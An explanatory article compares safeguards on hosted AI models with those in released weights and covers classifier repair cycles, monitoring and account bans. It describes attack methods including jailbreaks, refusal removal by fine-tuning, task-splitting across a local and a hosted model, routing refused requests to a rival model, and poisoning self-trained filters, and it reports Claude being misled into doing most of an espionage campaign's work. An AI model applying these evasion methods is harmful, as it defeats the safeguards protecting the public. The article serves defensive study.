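# Safeguards on hosted AI models, which can be repaired, and safeguards in released weights, which cannot

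## Who controls a model's safeguards after release

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. After training a model, a developer may keep the weights on its own servers, or a partner's, and let people send requests through an app or an API (an interface that other software uses to reach the model). Such a model is called hosted. If the developer instead posts the weights online for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are hosted. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, and OpenAI has released models of both kinds.

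Developers usually add safeguards both to models they host and to models whose weights they release. Safeguards are measures intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The form of release largely determines who controls the safeguards afterwards.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that "open-weight" is a more accurate term than the commonly used "open source" for most models with published weights, because their publishers withhold the training code and data. They also describe release as a spectrum, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take without restriction. For safeguards, the important point on that spectrum is where the weights can be downloaded, because people who download them have the model on their own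 disks and no longer need to send requests through someone else's servers.

The file need not be very large. The bigger of OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB. The largest open models need much more hardware. The chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), although users can also rent computers by the hour.

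### A request to a hosted model

Suppose that somebody asks a hosted chatbot how to produce a toxin. The details differ between developers, but the request typically meets five layers.

The developer of a hosted model knows something about the user's account before a question arrives. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages cover identity verification, age assurance and a Cyber Verification Program. In *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its Astra model, OpenAI says that accounts it assesses as higher risk get refusals on a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Often the request comes through another company's product, and then the developer sees only that company's account. Anthropic therefore invites its business customers to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that it can trace a violation to one person without learning the person's name.

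A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and can block those it flags as harmful. Anthropic trains classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless text, and runs them in real time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's response, and in a narrow set of cases Anthropic stops the response entirely.

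If the request gets through, it reaches a model that the developer has trained to refuse such questions. Developers do this mostly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, in this case human demonstrations of good answers and human ratings of answers. Some hosts also monitor the model's computation as it happens. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

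The **output classifier** is a second check, applied to what the model has written. An innocently worded question can pass the input check and still draw out an answer that is plainly about toxin production, and the output classifier gives the developer a chance to block that answer.

**Logging and later review.** The developer can log messages, search them later for patterns that no single message reveals, and ban users based on what it finds. Anthropic's safeguards plan includes offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

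Anthropic calls this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that each layer should catch misuse that the earlier ones missed. Only one layer, the model's training to refuse, is in the weights. The other four are software and staff around the model, and they work because the developer owns the machine it runs on.

### The same request to a downloaded copy

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it the same question at home, the publisher has no account to check and receives no logs. The publisher may have supplied input and output classifiers with the weights, but the user decides whether to run them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such filters are valuable to release but "trivial" for anyone with the model to disable.

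The only safeguards that stay with a downloaded model are those the publisher built into its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) classifies safeguards by how much control over the deployment each one needs. Removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse both shape the weights, so their effects go with every copy. Content filters and access rules work only if whoever controls the computer enforces them. For a downloaded copy, that is the user, who in the case of concern here is also the attacker.

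Many people use open-weight models only through a product built by another company, which can check accounts, run classifiers and keep logs much as the model's developer would. OpenAI told businesses adopting its open-weight models that in some contexts they would have to add safeguards to match the protections on its hosted service. Such safeguards can work well against misuse by the product's customers, but they do not affect anyone who downloads the weights directly.

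Honest users have reasons to want this independence. Solaiman and colleagues list among the benefits of local hosting that users can keep sensitive data private and keep exactly the same version of the model, which no outside party can alter or remove. This independence also helps malicious users, who, they note, can adapt a local copy and produce harmful content while nobody monitors them.

### Jailbreaks, patches and refusal removal

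Attackers have two broad ways around a safeguard. They can work on the input, or they can work on the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on some questions but not others. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to one model, which makes it far more useful to an attacker who needs help with a long project. Both hosted and open-weight models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

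The developer of a hosted system can issue a patch, which is a change to a deployed safeguard that closes a known bypass. The developer may retrain a classifier on the new attack, retrain the model, or tighten the rules for certain accounts. The repair time is the interval between the first use of a bypass and the deployment of a patch that stops it. Some bypasses come back after later changes, so OpenAI retests the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and it keeps a response team on duty around the clock for new ones. Developers also try to find bypasses before attackers do through red-teaming, in which they authorise people to attack the system to measure or improve it. Bengio and colleagues describe this process as a "cat and mouse" game. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they are usually responding to attacks that somebody has already found.

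The second way requires the weights. Fine-tuning, the technique that teaches a model to refuse, can also teach it to comply. Refusal removal means changing a model's weights so that it no longer declines harmful requests, and one common form goes by the name abliteration. After it the user needs no clever wording, because the altered model answers plain questions. This technique does not transfer easily to hosted models, as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) explains, since outsiders cannot get at their internals. (Some developers do let customers fine-tune hosted models, under the developer's supervision.)

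People who want a model without refusals no longer need the skill to remove them, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models (models altered to remove refusals) in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count uploads, many of which are presumably variants of the same few originals, and they don't measure how many people use the models to do harm.

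### The asymmetry

The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards after each attack it notices, whereas a developer that publishes weights must settle on safeguards by release day. Those safeguards then have to withstand every method of attack devised afterwards, for as long as copies exist. A static safeguard is one that its developer cannot change in copies already in circulation.

Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can also practise against its unchanging safeguards in private, trying thousands of variations of an attack and keeping the one that works. Each attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where it can trigger a classifier, leave a record and lead to the attacker losing their account. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can also use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed models, which would be harder to search directly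 because they are monitored.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls defence against harmful fine-tuning "strictly harder" than defence against jailbreaks, presumably because a person with the weights can send the model any input that a user of the hosted version could, and can also alter the model. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive unlimited retraining. They think work on tamper resistance (the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights) can at best make the retraining sufficiently burdensome.

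A publisher can still test a model for misuse before releasing its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used its own training tools to fine-tune the model for biological and cyber misuse. It concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the level it calls High capability. This is a sensible test for a release that nobody can reverse, and it bases the argument for safety on the model's limited abilities rather than its refusals. But OpenAI made that judgement in August 2025, about the methods available then. It acknowledged in the same document that after release it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

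Casper and colleagues contrast the release of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation found that the updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI rolled it back, replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch.

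Publishing a safer successor helps, but it mainly reaches users who were unlikely to misuse the old model. A hospital or software firm that learns of a flaw has good reason to install the new version, but an attacker who prefers the old one can keep using it, since existing copies behave as before. Bengio and colleagues note that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, while publishers of weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. They add that publishers can still deter many casual users by removing a model from sharing websites.

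| Power | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| See use | The developer can log requests and answers and search them later. | The publisher may see download counts. It sees nothing of what people do with local copies. |
| Change filters | The developer updates its classifiers on the server, for all users at once. | The publisher can offer a new filter. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use it. |
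| Retrain | The developer can replace the model for everyone or return to an earlier version. | The publisher can release a safer successor. Existing copies stay as they are. |
| Ban | The developer can warn, slow down or suspend an account. | There is no account to suspend. A licence may forbid a use, but the copy goes on working. |
| Withdraw | The developer can end all access through its own service. | The publisher can take down its download page. Copies elsewhere survive. |

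The hosted column lists what a developer can do, but the developer may do it late or badly. It cannot patch a bypass it has not noticed, and a patch does not remove answers that attackers have already saved. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on attacks and defences, describes barriers to adaptive defences that include delayed feedback about whether attacks succeed, false alarms, and the chance that a change creates a new vulnerability. Everything in the column also depends on the weights staying secret. A thief who copied them would have the model without any of the server-side layers, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

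The ability to repair safeguards explains only part of the difference between the columns. A hosted model whose developer never changed anything after launch would still have classifiers that users cannot switch off and weights that they cannot edit. Some improvements in hosted models also come from work other than responding to attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. A publisher of weights could also use such techniques before release, but the refusals they produce would then have to survive refusal removal.

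A test to isolate the value of repair would compare a continually maintained hosted system with the same system frozen on launch day, and let attackers adapt to both. It would measure how much protection being able to respond adds over a good defence that never changes. The survey recommends a similar approach to evaluation, with running totals of detections and harm over time instead of a fixed test set.

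## How a hosted safeguard is repaired after a bypass is found

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can usually respond fastest by changing the classifiers around its model instead of the model itself. Retraining a large model costs far more than retraining a small classifier, and the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). Retraining the model may also work less well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers at Anthropic trained a model on attacks that had succeeded against it, the resistance it gained did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

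### The repair cycle

Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, is one of the few companies that have published an account of how they patch a classifier from start to finish. Its safety filter screens the traffic of other companies' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Sangfor's staff used to patch the filter by hand. The security team found an attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the filter. Each threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026, a set of AI agents called SESG has done most of this work.

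A person or an automated system first has to notice the bypass. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customer feedback, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums, because they consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. Customers also find gaps that the staff missed. A bank, for example, might notice that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling. To find such gaps earlier, SESG converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its average distance to the ten most similar conversations in the filter's training data. It keeps the conversations whose average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples to their own neighbours, and groups them by topic. A human reviews a group once it has at least 30 members. This threshold filters out a lot of noise for the staff, but a rare kind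 of misuse could continue for a long time without reaching it.

The staff then confirm the failure and record it with a description and at least 30 examples. This step can show that the classifier was not at fault. When Anthropic tested an early version of its filters, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that retraining would not have fixed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer.

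Thirty examples are too few to train on, so language models write more. SESG produces about 4,000 per round, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless examples share styles and topics with the harmful ones, because otherwise the filter would learn to block any request that is in an unfamiliar style or about a topic such as gambling. For example, SESG pairs requests for help gambling illegally with requests for advice on avoiding illegal gambling. Sangfor uses three models, partly because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may decline to write the harmful half. Automated checks send malformed or mislabelled examples back to be rewritten.

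SESG starts retraining from the filter already in service. A filter tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat, either blocking nearly everything of that kind or passing nearly everything, so SESG weights the new training data toward the current filter's mistakes. If the retrained filter still falls short, SESG generates more data and retrains again.

Before deploying the new version, the developer has to check that it does not catch attacks simply by blocking more of everything. A classifier scores each text and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful blocking. One limit allowed wrongful blocking to rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges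 with ChatGPT. Tests on old conversations are quick, but it is more convincing to run the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this for a month with a later version. A month's trial for every patch would take longer than all the other steps combined.

How quickly the new classifier then goes into service depends on the company. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rapid Response* that companies need settled internal procedures and software that can test and release an update with little manual work.

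Ming and colleagues report that SESG adapts the filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These are the company's own figures, and they cover a small filter with 1.7 billion weights. The reported times also appear to start when staff confirm a problem. Repair time counts from the first use of the bypass, so an attack that circulates unreported for three weeks takes more than three weeks to repair, however fast the retraining is. Automation has made the later steps much faster, but it is much less clear whether it has helped staff find bypasses sooner.

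### From written rules to filters

A developer can make new training data without waiting for attackers to supply it, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. The system starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden.

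A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developer then translates and paraphrases these texts, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses another model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developer adds harmless questions collected from contractors and trains two classifiers on all of this data, one for inputs and one for outputs. Each classifier is a language model adapted to the task.

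After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. During training, each partial answer carries the label of the whole text it came from, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer before it is finished. Harmless answers still appear on users' screens as the model produces them, so users notice no difference.

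The staff cover a new kind of harm by editing the list and running the process again, and they can cover a new style of attack by adding it to the rewriting step. Sharma and colleagues say this let them adapt the classifiers quickly during development without collecting data by hand, but they do not say how many hours or days it took.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter summary of the same work, describes a test of the first generation on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

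An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so much of the improvement came from making the filters block fewer acceptable requests. The developers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model to save computing. Anthropic then left the improved filters unpatched during a week-long public challenge, in which one team found a universal jailbreak, so that result describes a defence that was not being updated. Anthropic said that on a live service it would investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filters, and update the filters if those users had found a way past them.

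Further testing showed that, because the two classifiers judged the question and the answer separately, an attacker could get a harmful answer that looked innocent on its own. More training examples would probably have been of limited help, since the output classifier did not receive the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but cost 50% more to run.

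The safeguard uses two stages to reduce computation. The first stage runs a light check on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. A false alarm here uses some extra computation but does not lead to a refusal, so the first check can be over-cautious. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in tests the combination performed better than either alone.

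The final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the old pair of classifiers used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also give a figure of 0.073% for the older type of system on production traffic, and measured from that, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

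Using a probe adds some maintenance, because it reads the activations of one particular model and the developer presumably has to train a new one whenever it replaces the model. An external classifier can stay in place. Some repairs, like this redesign, also take more than rerunning the training process. The first paper appeared in January 2025 and the second in January 2026, but we can't tell from these dates when Anthropic found each weakness or fixed it on its live service.

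### What one example is worth

Neither of these papers shows how much of the protection comes from adapting to observed attacks. Peng and colleagues had tested this in November 2024. For each of six types of jailbreak, they gave the defender a few successful examples, sometimes only one, and measured how often new attacks of the same type succeeded. They also prepared a variant of each type that the defender had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adjusts an old method after a patch.

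The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, all with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. The baseline was each system before it was repaired. Of the five repair methods the researchers compared, retraining the filter on many imitations of the observed attack worked best. To produce the imitations, a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak, keeping the style of the example and changing the harmful request.

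After retraining on one example of each type of attack, the filter cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% on average and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The variants still succeeded at about 6.4% of their former rate, compared with about 0.4% for the original attacks, a sixteenfold difference.

Most of the gain depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter on the observed examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. A simpler repair used a language model to write text patterns that match the attack, like those in an old-fashioned spam filter. This worked well on attacks of the same type but lost much more of its effect on variants than the filter did.

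The researchers set the retrained filter's threshold to keep refusals on WildChat at the level of the original system, and the measured false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that a filter wrongly blocks) rose only slightly. They caution that part of the good result may reflect familiarity with WildChat, because the retraining used harmless prompts from that collection, which the original filter had most likely never trained on.

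### Ten months of new jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues studied the same question over a longer period. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a small classifier on the first month's data. They left one copy unchanged and retrained a second every week on data labelled by humans. They also retrained a third every week, but used each version to label the new prompts as attacks or harmless, then trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct.

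| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A service with a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them at a 1% false-positive rate and 1,000 at a 0.1% rate. At the 0.1% rate, the fixed classifier missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained ones missed 0.3%. The fixed classifier also got worse over time. In the last month it caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, while the version that trained on its own labels still caught 99.7%.

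Retraining helped, and it needed no human labels after the first month. But the fixed classifier also did fairly well, perhaps partly because of how the researchers built the collection. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 texts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers drew ten texts a day, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising votes, and attached a different harmful request to each. A classifier in the study would often have seen the same text before with a different request at the end. The sampling imitates how popular jailbreaks spread among users who copy them, but the collection is not a record of what attackers sent to a real service.

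Training a classifier on its own labels also works less well when it starts with little human-labelled data or retrains less often. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained classifier could not reach a 0.1% false-positive rate, and at 1% it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, against 98.0% for the fixed classifier. When it retrained monthly instead of weekly, it did barely better than the fixed classifier at a 0.3% false-positive rate (95.6% against 95.5%). A classifier retrained on human labels caught 99.8% under the same conditions. Retraining a classifier on its own labels can evidently repeat its mistakes as well as update its knowledge.

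### When the developer never sees the attack

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer cannot recognise a harmful answer while the model is writing it, but can afterwards, using slower and more expensive checks. In their experiment, a second model judged which attacks had worked, and the defender received correctly identified examples. On a live service, somebody has to identify the successful attacks.

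Piet and colleagues built a tool to find jailbreaks. It looks for harmful answers, separates the suspected jailbreak from the accompanying request, and tests whether the same text also gets the model to answer ten unrelated harmful requests. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The researchers argue that a missed jailbreak will probably turn up soon afterwards if it becomes popular. This seems right for jailbreaks that people share on forums, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who keeps one secret and uses it a few times.

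Whether rapid repair is enough also depends on how much harm an attacker can do before the patch. Peng and colleagues accept that it may be inadequate on its own where a single answer could directly cause great harm. If an attacker needs help with many steps over several weeks, a patch in the second week can still stop the project. The case for rapid repair is also stronger if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous, because the developer may catch the trivial use.

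### When new attacks look nothing like old ones

Retraining works best when attacks change gradually. Piet and colleagues tested their self-training classifier on two kinds of machine-generated attack missing from their collection. Among attacks that drew a harmful answer, the classifier caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Their slower tool, which detects jailbreaks by what they do and ignores their wording, caught 51% and 79%. They suggest using this tool to flag new types of attack for human analysts, who can then add examples to the classifier's training data.

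Filters from large companies also miss jailbreaks they were not trained on. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama Guard 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it blocked 72. When they disguised the same requests with three jailbreaks that were not in its training data, it blocked 50, 20 and 12. Their own filter measures how far each prompt is from its training data, flags those that are too far away as unfamiliar, and retrains on them. It flagged 95.5% of the new jailbreaks and reached its best defence against a new type after a median of two training updates.

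However, an update is only a training step, and the count of updates leaves out the time needed for testing and release. On ordinary prompts the filter scored 85% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, which is well short of what a service with millions of users would need. Ming and colleagues also object that a harmful request in ordinary words can look familiar, so it may never trigger the retraining. They therefore search separately for conversations with unusual subjects.

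The results on the variants in *Rapid Response* are more encouraging, but the researchers designed those variants in advance. Real attackers can watch which attempts fail after a patch and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may be able to design attacks that exploit its weaknesses, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the classifier. Both sets of results probably overstate how well the repairs would hold against a determined attacker.

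### Corrupted training data

Attackers can corrupt a filter that is trained on its users' prompts. If an attacker sends many harmful prompts that the current version passes, and the developer reuses that version's labels without checking them, the next version will be trained to pass those prompts too. Someone could also try to get a harmless subject blocked by associating it with attacks.

The ten-month study gives limited evidence on this. Its self-trained classifier did not drift into error, which the researchers attribute to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. When they retrained it on only the half of the data it was least certain about, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the fixed classifier. But these mistakes were the classifier's own, and the study did not include anyone trying to mislead it.

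How easily an attacker can interfere with a system's repairs depends on where its data comes from. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that updates itself at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, from public jailbreak datasets and research papers, without human intervention. It treats a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality, and an attacker might be able to inflate that popularity. The first Constitutional Classifiers drew their harmless examples from contractors and none from user traffic, which leaves attackers much less room to interfere but makes the examples less like real use. Sangfor uses live traffic, but has a person confirm each new threat before retraining. That check presumably takes up much of the two hours of staff time that each repair still needs.

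## Watching usage and banning accounts

A classifier judges one exchange at a time, but some misuse only becomes visible over many. In January 2025, an attacker who had used ChatGPT detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that he had asked it about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb. Blocking questions about fireworks law would annoy many people and stop few attackers. But somebody who read all three questions together, which a hosted model's logs make possible, might have had reason to look further.

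### Patterns across requests

Repeated flags are the easiest pattern to notice. A student may trigger a filter once with a clumsy question, but an account that triggers it hundreds of times is probably probing it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports an automated attack that got past strong single-request filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. Developing the attack triggered many flags, which the paper gives as a reason to monitor across requests too.

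Account records can also connect users who seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account that logged in through the same proxies (servers that hide a user's location) as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer looking at each one separately would have had little reason to suspect them.

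A harmful task is harder to spot when the user has split it into harmless-looking parts. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI threat report from February 2025 on people who applied for jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of the recruitment process. Drafting a cover letter looks harmless on its own, and the fraud shows only when someone looks at the whole sequence. Anthropic had similar trouble with a buyer who was probably supplying Russian government and defence customers. The buyer asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, which all look like normal office work. But the same account also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and one such document can change how a reviewer reads the rest of the account.

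### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a biological case from May 2026, in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Reviewers then opened a fuller investigation because the applicants presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute.

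The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It routed their traffic through US servers to hide their location. Its developer also built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that same month, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

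The last step is to use the case to improve the filters, since an investigation can find misuse that they missed. After investigating six cases of work on conventional weapons, Anthropic said it had used the findings in its safeguards and had recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

A developer can ban an account without proving a harmful purpose. Two of the biological cases involved researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The classifier let most of that work through because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm. Anthropic banned these researchers for using Claude from regions it does not serve. That rule is simpler to apply than judging a scientist's intentions, but it would not have caught the same work by somebody in a permitted country.

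### How long misuse runs before a ban

Monitoring often stops misuse only after some of it has succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and labelled GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software broke each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the campaign's peak, Claude made several requests per second, faster than any human operator could.

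The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. By then the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. There was also evidence that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning a Claude account does not fix a vulnerability in a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans.

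Anthropic says with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign. Its full report does not give the evidence for this, and the company acknowledges there that it could see only the use of Claude. The report also gives no start date for the campaign, so the ten days cover the investigation but not the time the campaign ran undetected.

The biological cases vary much more in length. A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the riskiest of this work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case (the group that includes smallpox), a user had Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, draft an entire grant application in about an hour,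 so a review that takes days would have come too late. The classifiers did not block the request, partly because the proposal was about weakening the virus.

| Case | How long the activity ran | What Anthropic could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | The start date is unknown. Bans followed over ten days after detection. | What the attackers did outside Claude |
| Bird flu research, 2026 | Several weeks | Whether anyone intended harm |
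| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | The thieves used one stolen API key for about three weeks. | Whether they really could control customers' car chargers, as they claimed |
| Drone-swarm software, Russia | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Whether Russian state bodies paid for it, as the team claimed |
| Guided-rocket software, Yemen | Unknown | The full extent of the weapons programme |

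Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in any of the five biological cases meant to cause harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that scientists doing research with possible military uses want to use Claude enough to evade the controls on it, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon.

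### Recognising a task split into parts

Published cases cannot show how often monitoring fails, because the developer does not know what it missed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown and colleagues, first released in June 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this under controlled conditions. The benchmark assumes an attacker with two models. A weak open-weight model on the attacker's own computer will attempt anything but lacks the knowledge for hard tasks, and a strong hosted model has the knowledge but refuses harmful requests. The attacker uses the weak model to split a task into innocent-looking questions, asks the strong model those questions, and has the weak model combine the answers.

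The benchmark measures how much the strong model adds. If *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes correctly with both models, and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone, the uplift is

uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak).

Most existing tests were unsuitable for this because weak models could already answer the questions or strong models did not refuse them. The researchers therefore had a language model write thousands of new questions. They kept a question only if weak models got it wrong, well-guarded models refused it, and several strong models with less strict training agreed on the answer. About 1% passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. The researchers also made 15 questions on cybersecurity, where the uplift was smaller.

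GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting helped less against models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and it scored higher with jailbreaks than with splitting. These scores overstate what the attacker gained, since the weak model could get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

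The uplift was smaller when the attacker's own model was stronger. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, and 85% with Gemini's help. The benchmark also relied on agreement among models instead of expert checking, and answering fifty questions with fixed answers is very different from carrying out a real laboratory project. Still, it shows fairly clearly that a model can refuse almost every harmful question and yet supply much of the information.

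The researchers then tried to detect the attacks. They scored each detector by how well it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Meta's Llama Guard 3, reading one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

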